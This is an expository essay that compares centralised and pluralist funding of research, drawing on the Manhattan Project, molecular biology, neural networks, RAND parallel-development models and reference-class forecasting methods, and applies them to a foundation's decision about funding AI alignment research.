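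García Deister thinks her criticism should have gone further. Her example is the operon, a group of bacterial genes that switch on and off together. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris used it to explain how bacteria make the enzymes for digesting milk sugar only when the sugar is present. Historians often present gene regulation as one of the fundamental problems the Rockefeller Foundation had set out to solve, and the operon as the solution. García Deister objects that this makes the field's later achievements look like answers to questions fixed in advance. She quotes the philosopher Richard Burian, who thinks that most interesting scientific problems can be reformulated and that researchers have to approach them opportunistically.

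Part of the disagreement arises because "molecular biology" has had more than one meaning. Olby (1990) points out in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that the people who introduced the term in the 1930s and 1940s conceived of the subject broadly. The molecular biology of the 1950s was narrower and joined the study of structure to genetics. Weaver may deserve credit for the broad subject even if he did little to bring about the narrow one.

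Weaver probably did speed up the field by paying for instruments and for people who worked across disciplines, but he did not choose the question that made it famous. A funder who copied him would concentrate on a general direction and leave the scientists considerable freedom within it. That falls somewhere between the two advisers' plans, so his example doesn't clearly support either.

The same field later produced a much better case for central organisation. The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read all of the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Government agencies and charities planned it jointly, and a few large centres did most of the sequencing. CSPO credits the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, with a strong leadership role. The project announced its completion in 2003, two years ahead of schedule. But by 1990 its leaders knew what they were looking for, had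 a method that worked, and could measure progress by counting letters. From 1998 they also faced competition from Celera, a private company that aimed to read the genome faster by another method and pushed the public project to hurry.

### The perceptron and the lean years

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced an early kind called the perceptron in the late 1950s, with money from the US Navy. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by changing the weights slightly after each mistake.

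In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers, published the book *Perceptrons*, which proved how limited such machines are. In the simplest example, a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. Since the perceptron must output "no" when both inputs are 0, *t* cannot be negative. Since it must output "yes" when either input alone is 1, *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*, so *a* + *b* is more than 2*t*, and therefore more than *t*. But then it also outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1, so no choice of weights and threshold gives the right answer in all four cases.

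An extra layer of units between the inputs and the output solves this problem. But nobody then had a good way to train such a layer, and Minsky and Papert judged that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile".

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that researchers could interpret the results in *Perceptrons* in more than one way. In the usual story, the book proved that neural networks were a dead end, and the field gave them up. Olazaran thinks this verdict became official because symbolic AI, a rival approach that represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules, was establishing itself, with its own leaders and its own system for allocating resources. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history. Papert (1988) was ironic about his own part in it, and compared the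 standard version to a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

Olazaran's account supports the second adviser's argument. If he is right, neural networks lost support partly because of who controlled the money and the field's reputation, which is the danger she sees in a single director. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) examines separately how the controversy ended for Rosenblatt and for two Californian groups. One of these groups, led by Bernard Widrow at Stanford, turned to removing noise from electronic signals, so some of the work continued under another name.

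Work also continued elsewhere. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for Japan's public broadcaster, described a layered network for recognising patterns. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train the middle layers by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Yann LeCun, at the telephone company AT&T's Bell Laboratories, used it to read handwritten digits, and banks later used his networks to read cheques. Even so, by about 2000 most researchers in machine learning preferred other methods.

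The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was one of the few funders to go against this opinion. In 2004 it started a small programme under Hinton, by then in Toronto, and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio took part. The programme's funding was modest, but it brought together people who had trouble getting attention for their work elsewhere.

### What happened in 2012

The result that changed most people's minds came from a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Contestants received about 1.2 million of them, sorted into 1,000 categories, and had to write a program that could label new ones. The program could make five guesses for each photograph, and an error meant that none was right.

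In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network with about 60 million weights in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, while the best competing entry's was 26.2 per cent. The year before, the winning error rate had fallen by only two or three percentage points. Within a few years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

This is a strong example of a few stubborn people keeping a neglected idea alive. But the Toronto network also depended on fast computer chips and on ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built for general research on vision, with no special interest in reviving neural networks.

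The team trained the network for five or six days on two graphics cards, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it is no better than the alternatives. She argues that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, argues that engineers could have built special circuits for neural networks decades earlier, but that these would have needed so much silicon that probably nobody could have afforded them.

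If that is right, a generous grant to Rosenblatt's successors in 1975 would not have produced the 2012 result by 1985, though it might have kept more people in the field or led someone to backpropagation sooner. Hooker's argument still gives the second adviser a reason to be patient with approaches that seem to have failed, since the machines of the time may have been the problem. But Hooker also expects specialised chips to make it more and more costly to depart from popular approaches, which gives the adviser reason to worry that twenty small grants may not be enough to test an idea that current hardware handles badly.

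The later gains came from concentrated resources. By 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a language model, with several hundred thousand times as much computation as the Toronto team had used. Only a few organisations could pay for that. They were scaling up a family of methods that already worked, so their success is little evidence of how the field should have spent its money in 1975. But scattered researchers don't deserve all the credit for today's AI systems, because concentrated resources were a large part of what made those systems good.

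Other neglected ideas failed. In the 1960s Rosenblatt tried to transfer learned behaviour between rats by injecting untrained animals with extracts from the brains of trained ones. Little came of it, and people rarely mention it when they argue for backing unpopular research. The second adviser has named one unpopular approach in AI that eventually succeeded, but she has not said how many other unpopular approaches received funding for decades without any return.

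### Did pluralism cause the breakthroughs?

Pluralism caused a breakthrough only if the breakthrough would have been less likely, or later, without it. In molecular biology, the variety of approaches seems to meet this test. Working out the structure of DNA took both X-ray photographs, which gave evidence of a spiral, and Chargaff's ratios, which gave evidence that A matches T. Nirenberg and Matthaei succeeded with an approach quite different from the theorists'. If biologists had put all their effort into proteins in 1940, or into mathematical codes in 1955, they would probably have lost years.

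The case for independent funders is weaker in molecular biology. Rockefeller money supported a large share of the work, and a government agency employed the two men who began to decipher the genetic code. Avery is the best exception, because he worked in an institute that ran on principles Weaver did not share. A single broad-minded funder might also have supported him, but Weaver judged projects by how well they fitted his programme's theme, and in the 1930s a study of pneumonia bacteria might not have qualified.

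Neural networks offer better evidence for independence. Most experts had turned against the approach, so a funder that deferred to them would have dropped it, but CIFAR kept supporting it. Its programme became known in 2006 for training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, but the Toronto team that won in 2012 trained its network directly on labelled pictures with backpropagation. The programme seems to have mattered more because it kept skilled people working on neural networks than because it picked the right technique.

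The idea would probably also have survived without these funders. Several people discovered versions of backpropagation independently, including Paul Werbos, who described one in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Once cheap graphics cards and large collections of photographs existed, somebody would probably have tried big neural networks again. Independent funding most likely brought the result forward by some years. That speedup could be very valuable to a foundation that thinks alignment research is urgent, though it is a smaller effect than saving the idea.

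The adviser must also defend her premise that alignment research is equally open. It does resemble biology in 1940 more than it resembles the bomb programme in late 1942, because researchers disagree about what a solution would look like. But twenty years passed between the start of Weaver's programme and the double helix, and more than fifty between the first perceptrons and the 2012 contest. A funder who expects powerful AI systems soon cannot count on having that much time.

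Both fields also had ways to show that an unpopular approach worked. Anyone could compare the double helix with the X-ray measurements, and the ImageNet contest scored every entry by the same rule. When Nirenberg presented his result in Moscow in August 1961, only a few people came. Crick heard about it and arranged for him to speak again to a much larger audience, although the result contradicted Crick's own scheme. Nirenberg could show that a known message had produced a known protein in a test tube. A grant holder with a new test for deception in AI systems could not offer such a conclusive demonstration.

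## When conflicting cases can both be right

Two historical cases conflict only if they support different answers to the same question. The Manhattan Project is evidence about how to build a weapon quickly once physicists understand the basic process, while the history of DNA is mostly evidence about how scientists come to understand a process. The foundation's advisers can each be right about their own case, and part of their dispute disappears once they say which decision each case bears on.

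The table compares the three cases by the four things a funder can concentrate, and by how much people knew at the time.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Molecular biology, 1932–53 | Neural networks, 1969–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A usable bomb before the war ended | A broad direction, biology based on physics and chemistry | No shared goal |
| Authority | One director | Weaver within his programme, other institutes outside it | Many funders, most of whom followed the same expert opinion |
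| Money and people | Nearly $2 billion in one programme | Small grants to many laboratories | Little for neural networks until they won in 2012 |
| Technical approach | Several for each main problem | Many | Most of the field on rival methods, a few groups on networks |
| Stage of knowledge | Basic process understood, quantities and engineering uncertain | Nobody knew what genes were made of | Idea well known, its potential in dispute |

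The advisers have the least to disagree about in the row on technical approach, because none of the three cases supports putting all the money into a single method. Groves and Weaver both paid for several approaches at once, and the lean years of neural networks are a warning because the field nearly abandoned them.

How much researchers already knew may explain much of the difference in funding. Heavy spending on the bomb, the human genome and large language models came after researchers had found something that worked, or had good reason to think it would. Weaver's small grants and CIFAR's modest programme came before that point. An adviser who cites the bomb and one who cites DNA may therefore be describing different stages of the same process. This pattern is plausible but unproven, because there are few cases and the advisers picked most of them.

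The cases still differ in the row on authority. Groves could move money between methods because he controlled all of it, while neural network research got through its worst years partly because one funder disagreed with the others. Economists and philosophers have built models that help with this, although most of them deal with the easier question of how many approaches to fund.

### How many prototypes to build

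Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked on that question in the 1950s. They had seen that weapons rarely turned out as planned. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) describes six fighter planes. Four ended up with different engines from the ones their designers had chosen, and only one of the six kept both its planned technology and its planned military role.

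In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson modeled the choice mathematically. Parallel work looked best when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design to back, and could build prototypes for much less than the complete system would cost. In 1961 he published a worked example, which Scherer re-examined in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and tests then show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design will also work eventually, but needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes one plane, choosing a good design if it has one.

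With a single prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6², or 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million. The extra prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million later, and the plane arrives about seven months sooner. The other rows of this table use the same assumptions.

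| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Total if a month's delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Nelson put the cost of a month's delay at $1 million, which made building three prototypes at once the best choice. But he had left out the option in the last row. Scherer pointed out that the Air Force could build one prototype and start another only if the first proved poor. This saves about $10.4 million compared with building three at once but takes 19 months longer, so it is the better of the two plans if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000. Groves thought time mattered more than money and would have built all three at once.

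William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) called these the parallel and sequential strategies. They studied actual projects and ran a computer simulation of the manager's decision. They concluded that managers could collect the economic data needed to choose between the two, and that ignoring it was probably expensive.

### Where extra approaches stop paying

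Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gives a general rule for independent approaches that cost the same and each succeed with probability *p*, when one success is enough. The chance that at least one of *N* approaches succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The *N*th approach adds *p* × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ to that chance, since it makes a difference only if all the others fail. A funder should keep adding approaches as long as this increase, multiplied by the value of a solution, exceeds the cost of one approach.

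Suppose each approach has a 20 per cent chance of success. Funding three gives a 49 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and funding ten gives an 89 per cent chance. The fourth approach adds 10 percentage points and the tenth adds less than 3. If a solution is worth 20 times the cost of one approach, the funder should stop at seven, and if it is worth 100 times the cost, at fourteen.

Suppose each approach has a 5 per cent chance of working. If a solution is worth 20 times the cost of trying one approach, the first approach only breaks even. If it is worth 100 times that cost, the funder should pay for 32 approaches. So when each approach is unlikely to work, the best choice can be a large programme or none, depending on what success is worth.

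Lenfle reports that RAND's research found rapidly falling returns beyond three or four parallel efforts. Nelson's fighter case fits this finding, because a fourth prototype adds $5.7 million to the expected cost and saves less than three months. Those prototypes were expensive and each had a 40 per cent chance of being good, so the RAND figure is a reasonable guide for similar projects but a poor one for a search among cheap options that are each unlikely to succeed.

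The right number of approaches can depend on who is paying, so a company and a public agency could both be right to pursue different numbers of AIDS vaccines. According to *Structuring the NP Pipeline* (2012), most of the companies involved supported more than one prototype vaccine but rarely pursued more than three at once. By February 1998 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a public agency, had run early trials of 19 candidates. A company can keep only part of what a vaccine is worth to society, and Scherer notes that the best number of approaches for society is larger when inventors capture only some of the benefit.

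The number also rises when a second success is still useful. Scherer modelled this by throwing simulated darts at a board with 100 hidden payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. When throws were cheap, it was profitable to keep going for at least 100 throws, even though about 36 of them hit a payoff that an earlier dart had found. A funder whose approaches complement one another similarly has reason to continue after one success.

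Funders can also mix the two strategies. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial had a 1 per cent chance of success, and the most profitable single round had 108 trials. With two rounds, the best plan was to run 87 trials, then another 87 if none had worked. This took 1.42 years on average instead of one, but it was substantially more profitable because a success in the first round could make the second unnecessary. Adding a third or fourth round made little difference.

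### What early tests can reveal

Nelson's plan is an example of staged narrowing, which means starting several approaches and dropping some as evidence comes in. This works only if the early evidence is cheap and informative. Klein imagined a $100 million project whose manager learns nothing until all the money is spent, so she has to rely on the initial estimates, however bad they are. If spending $15 or $20 million would remove much of the uncertainty, she should start several projects and eliminate them one by one.

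Klein thought the second situation was more common. A jet-engine company could test a preliminary model for $5 to $15 million and predict the final engine's performance much better than from a design study. Serious problems still sometimes appeared after the company had spent $150 million. In eight missile programmes, estimates of the completion date generally became more accurate at a fairly steady rate.

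Scherer, in a comment printed with Klein's paper, replied that tests show early whether a design is feasible and roughly how well it performs, but usually don't show until late how reliable it is, what it costs to run or how useful it will be. He also listed two drawbacks of parallel projects that Klein's argument left out. They spread the best engineers thinly, and they can give managers more options than they have time to judge. Scherer had seen decision making break down for that second reason.

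Later evidence gives some support to Scherer. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, found that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained the choices and outcomes in 21 actual projects. Starting several approaches may still be right when learning is slow, but the funder has to support them for longer before it can safely drop any.

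Sometimes tests reveal so little that running more of them hardly helps. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* reports a simulation in which more complex problems normally called for more parallel trials. But when unforeseen factors could affect the outcome, each trial revealed less as complexity grew, and the best number of trials could fall. If the team also could not test under realistic conditions, it did better to adjust its approach by trial and error than to try several approaches and choose the best.

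### Approaches that fail together

The calculations so far assume that each approach succeeds or fails independently of the others. If ten projects on the chemistry of genes in 1940 had used ten different techniques but all assumed that genes were made of protein, they would all have failed.

Suppose ten approaches share a premise that has a 50 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each has a 40 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. Each approach has a 20 per cent chance overall (0.5 × 0.4), but funding more of them helps much less than it would if they did not share the premise and each had an independent 20 per cent chance.

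| Approaches funded | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance of at least one success with the shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Adding approaches that share the premise cannot raise the last column above 0.50. An eleventh would add about a tenth of a percentage point, while an approach with the same 20 per cent chance of success that did not depend on the premise would add ten points. A committee that scores applications one at a time would miss this difference, because the two approaches are equally likely to succeed.

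The adviser who wants twenty unconnected grants therefore has reason to worry about a single director. Scherer observed that when one organisation runs several approaches, those approaches tend to stay close to the ideas its professional leaders favour. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which protect a returning warhead by absorbing heat. But separate funders who read the same papers can also share an assumption, so twenty grants from twenty boards may be no safer than a single director's programme.

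Her plan also has a problem with minimum costs. Suppose the foundation has 10 units to spend, and each approach has a 20 per cent chance of success if it gets at least 4 units and no chance otherwise. Ten equal shares of 1 unit would then achieve nothing, while fully funding two approaches would give a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one succeeds, with 2 units left over. If each approach needed only 1 unit, funding all ten would raise that chance to 89 per cent. The advisers could therefore agree on how promising every approach is and still disagree about the number of grants, because they differ on what a serious attempt costs.

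### How researchers divide themselves up

Researchers can end up working on different approaches without a director. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that ambition can help bring this about. If every scientist chose the method most likely to work, they would all choose the same one, even though the field might do better if a few worked on the alternative.

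Suppose that if ten researchers all work on method A, it has a 60 per cent chance of solving their problem. If two of them move to method B, A's chance falls only to 57 per cent, and B has a 20 per cent chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the field's chance of a solution rises from 60 per cent to 1 − 0.43 × 0.8, or about 66 per cent.

A researcher who only wants the problem solved by the likeliest method would stay with A. But suppose the solver wins a prize, and everyone using the winning method is equally likely to get it. With all ten researchers on A, each has a 6 per cent chance of the prize. If B has a 12 per cent chance of success with one person working on it, the first to switch doubles her chance of the prize, so a researcher who wants credit has a reason to try B.

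Kitcher's argument depends on researchers knowing how likely each method is to work and how many people are using it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) that real scientists know much less. In their simulations, scientists who could see only what some of their colleagues were doing no longer divided themselves well among the methods. The argument still shows that independent researchers won't necessarily all choose the favourite method, but not that they will spread out in useful proportions.

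Sharing results can also lead researchers to concentrate on the same method. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between methods whose success rates they did not know. Each scientist used whichever method looked better, observed the results and shared them with the colleagues she was connected to. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group usually agreed sooner, but it was more likely to agree on the worse method. A few unlucky results could lead all of them to abandon the better one, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

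In a simpler, invented example, an old treatment works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one for 60 per cent. A laboratory that tries the new treatment on ten patients has about a one in six chance of seeing four or fewer successes. If nine other laboratories read that result and drop the new treatment, the field loses the better option because of one unlucky trial. If all ten run their own trials before reading anyone else's, the chance that they all get such a bad result is less than one in ten million.

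Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the human stomach, and most researchers stopped looking. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do live there, and doctors eventually accepted that they cause most ulcers. If fewer researchers had trusted the 1954 study, somebody might have found the bacteria decades sooner.

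But restricting communication also delays news of good results, and Zollman found that it could harm groups whose members already held very strong opinions, because they stayed divided for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested his result over a wider range of conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Less communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data from each test and only a small difference between the methods. In easier conditions, sharing everything was just as accurate and faster.

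So a funder has no general reason to keep its grant holders from talking to one another. The case for keeping them apart is strongest early on, when results are noisy and a field might abandon an approach after one bad study. We can infer little from the model about a group like the one at Los Alamos, where members shared information at a weekly meeting but the director could keep people working on an unpopular method.

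### Who chooses when nobody has a list

Almost all of these models start from a known list of approaches. Nelson's Air Force knows which prototypes it could build, and Kitcher's scientists know which methods they could use. This is often realistic. *The simple economics of research portfolios* observes that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge. In that situation, a single authority has advantages because it can compare the approaches, check whether they share a premise, and fund each one well enough for a proper test.

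Concentrating research can also avoid duplicated work. The model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* suggests that competing firms may duplicate one another's research far more than is useful. But in the model in *The road not taken*, a merger between firms reduces both the duplication and the variety of the projects they develop.

The two advisers disagree most about approaches that are not on any list. The leading theorists of the genetic code would probably not have put Nirenberg and Matthaei's experiment high on their lists. Even when someone proposes a new approach, the people in charge may not see its value. In another paper on invention, Nelson (1959) noted that established companies had often failed to recognise how profitable radically new inventions could be, so inventors had to start new firms, as happened with radio and the jet engine.

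Suppose a funder has a 30 per cent chance of recognising a good but strange idea. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If all five share the same opinions, the chance stays at 30 per cent. But five independent funders will also accept more bad ideas. If each has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad one, at least one of the five will do so 41 per cent of the time.

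The answer also depends on how much the idea costs to test. Suppose the five funders have 2 units of funding each, a single authority would have all 10, and the idea has a 20 per cent chance of working if someone pays for a proper test.

| | Test costs 2 units | Test costs 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Five funders who cannot combine their money | 0.17 | 0 |
| Five funders who can | 0.17 | 0.09 |

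If a test costs 4 units, five funders who can combine their money need at least two of them to like the idea, which happens 47 per cent of the time. They still do better than the single authority. If the test cost all 10 units, all five would have to agree, and the idea would almost never be tested.

The adviser who wants one director can reply that a good director recognises strange ideas more than 30 per cent of the time, and that funders rarely combine their money as readily as this. His colleague can reply that directors who are confident in their judgement are the most likely to miss something. They could settle some of this by asking what a fair test would cost and how many reviewers like the idea, but only for approaches that someone has already proposed.

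## Methods for weighting several reference classes

The foundation can use both advisers' reference classes, along with others, and give more weight to those that seem more like alignment research. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended this as an answer to reference class tennis in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). In one of his examples, a visitor to San Francisco wants to know which restaurant she will enjoy. She weights online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own record of liking Asian food by how well each usually predicts her enjoyment.

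Muehlhauser also wanted people to say "an outside view" or "some outside views" instead of "the outside view". Saying "the" gives one class a special status, so people become overconfident in it and may never discuss how much the others should count. This advice is good and easy to follow, but it does not determine the weights. The foundation makes its decision once, so it cannot learn them by trial, as the visitor can by eating out often enough to learn whether her friend has good taste. Hanson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, preferred categories and judgements of similarity that a substantial intellectual community had already found useful. That would favour a category such as "applied research", which economists have used for decades, over one that somebody made up during the argument.

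### Kyburg's rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics left open how many cases make the statistics reliable. Henry Kyburg's answer was to give each class a range instead of a single success rate. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes Kyburg's rules and a computer program that applies them. For any two classes, the main rules are roughly these:

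1. If one range lies inside the other, the classes agree, and the forecaster uses the tighter range.
2. If neither range lies inside the other, the classes disagree. When one class is part of the other, she uses the smaller class.
3. If they disagree and neither class is part of the other, she uses neither and looks for a third.

The first adviser had 40 programmes, of which 14 succeeded. When he kept only those with budgets like the foundation's, he had 12 programmes and 6 successes. Suppose 1 of the last 3 succeeded. The usual 95 per cent confidence intervals are 22 to 50 per cent for the 40 programmes, 25 to 75 per cent for the 12, and 6 to 79 per cent for the 3. The range for the 12 does not contain the range for the 40, so the two disagree and he uses the 12. The range for the 3 contains the range for the 12, so those two agree and he keeps the tighter one. He should therefore stop narrowing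 at 12 programmes and report a 25 to 75 per cent chance of success.

But these ranges depend on the confidence level he chose, and so does the class that Kyburg's rules select. With 50 per cent intervals, the ranges shrink to 30–40, 40–60 and 18–53 per cent. The range for the 3 programmes now conflicts with the range for the 12 and overrides it, so the answer is 18 to 53 per cent.

The third rule covers the fifty-year-old cyclist with diabetes, whose risk of a heart attack was 10 per cent in one class and 2 per cent in the other. The forecaster would like records of cyclists with diabetes. If she has none, Loui gives a formula for combining two rates *x* and *y*, which she may use if nothing else she knows conflicts with the result:

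*xy* / (1 − *x* − *y* + 2*xy*)

For the cyclist, the formula gives 0.2 per cent, far below both rates. It treats the rates as independent pieces of evidence and starts from even odds. Even odds are reasonable for Loui's own example, whether the New York Mets will win a baseball game, but not for the earlier example, in which only about 4 per cent of fifty-year-olds had heart attacks.

Loui also found that most of the computing went into finding candidate classes and working out which were part of others. Facts from anywhere in the system's knowledge could matter, so he thought the method suited problems such as diagnosis, where avoiding errors is more important than speed. The foundation has a more basic difficulty, because neither adviser's class is part of the other's. If their ranges disagree and they have no third class, the rules give them no estimate.

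### Structured analogies

Kyburg's rules need counts of cases. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, developed a procedure that needs only people who can remember similar situations. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested it on disputes such as strikes and hostile takeovers. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, where possible, lists the ways it could end.
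2. She recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as he can.
4. He notes how each case resembles the new one and how it differs, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a fixed rule. In the test, she took the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar.

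The experts therefore supply the cases and the similarity weights, which set how much each past case counts, but they do not make the forecast. According to the working version of the paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), the test used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and excluded answers from experts who recognised them.

| Conflict | Correct by chance | Experts' unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
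|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee whose job was downgraded | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in new factories | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| New way of selling appliances | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries disputing a river | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
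| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The experts' unaided forecasts were little better than chance, and structured analogies were more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts. If the method made no difference, an advantage this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time. But eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted 44 forecasts as unaided judgement because the experts had tried to think of analogies and failed. That choice probably did not inflate the method's advantage, since these forecasts were somewhat more accurate than the other unaided ones.

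The evidence on weighting is mixed. In Green and Armstrong's study, forecasts were right 56 per cent of the time when the expert had thought of two or more cases, and 38 per cent when the expert had thought of one. The forecasts normally used only the closest case, so the difference may have arisen because a longer list gave the expert a better closest case, or because people who can think of several cases know more. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 rated analogies, some of which used the similarity ratings as weights, accuracy was only 39 or 40 per cent.

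Relying on the closest case can also go badly. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on Milford Haven, a Welsh port they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near the Welsh port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

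The most accurate forecasts came from experts who had thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. These forecasts were right 60 per cent of the time, but there were only 23 of them. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* later gave 60 per cent as the accuracy of structured analogies in general, which overstates it.

The foundation could use this procedure cheaply, and it should probably keep rating cases separate from making the forecast. When the experts predicted something different from what their own analogies implied, which happened in 22 instances, they were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. The foundation could not expect similar accuracy, though, because the eight conflicts ended in decisions that people could look up, and an expert on strikes has seen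 many strikes, while nobody has seen an alignment problem solved.

### Forecasts weighted by similarity

With more data, a forecaster can average the outcomes of many past cases and let the closer ones count for more. Suppose a studio wants to predict what a film will earn. It picks three earlier films, rates their similarity to the new one as 8, 5 and 2, and finds that they earned $120 million, $60 million and $30 million. These are invented numbers. The forecast is

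(8 × 120 + 5 × 60 + 2 × 30) / (8 + 5 + 2) = $88 million.

An unweighted average would have given $70 million. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* also uses a similarity-weighted average, to estimate how often words occur together when one of them is too rare to have useful statistics of its own. It reports that keeping only the most similar words does little harm to the results, at least for the best versions of the method.

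Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested two ways of using past cases in business. In a study of private-equity investments, decision makers did better with a reference class of analogies than with a few analogies they already knew. In a study of film revenues, combining reference classes with judgements of similarity produced better forecasts than regression models, the standard statistical approach. The film study is more useful for weighting because it compared a similarity-based method with a serious alternative.

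McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a private-equity exercise in which a group's median forecast return for an ongoing investment was about 50 per cent, more than double the figure for the most similar investments. The gap suggests that the group was too optimistic, but the investment had not finished, so the exercise could not show which figure was closer to the actual return. In the same article, the head of a major film studio said he typically used one earlier film in a forecast and had never used more than two.

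Someone still has to judge which cases are similar. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, criticise both Lovallo's study and the one on structured analogies for leaving this to people, who tend to choose the cases that come to mind most easily. They also describe a trade-off between a large class, which may contain cases that have little in common with the new one, and a small class of close matches, which can easily give a biased forecast.

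Theising and colleagues tested measures of similarity against past outcomes. To forecast a company's sales growth, they found companies that had once resembled it on a single measure, such as size or profit margin, and looked at how their sales then grew. If a measure works well, about a tenth of actual outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast range, another tenth in the next, and so on. They ran this check on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019 and found that past operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, was particularly good for choosing comparable firms.

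This is the best answer so far to the objection that similarity is subjective, because the measure was tested against known outcomes. But the test required more than 300,000 yearly observations. A funder could run a similar test on a few hundred research programmes to see whether budget size or the state of knowledge at the start better predicted success. It would have to record failures carefully, because fewer than half of the firm records could be followed for ten years, and unsuccessful research programmes are probably at least as easy to lose track of.

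### Choosing without forecasts

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler went further and left out probabilities. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), a case consists of a problem, what somebody did about it, and the result. To judge an option *a* for a new problem *p*, the decision maker looks only at past cases in which someone chose *a*, and calculates

*U*(*a*) = sum of *s*(*p*, *q*) × *u*(*r*),

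where *s*(*p*, *q*) is the similarity of the new problem to the old problem *q*, and *u*(*r*) is how good the result *r* was. She chooses the option with the highest total. Results count as positive if they were better than she was hoping for and negative if they were worse, and an option that nobody has tried scores zero. So she may keep repeating something adequate without ever looking for something better.

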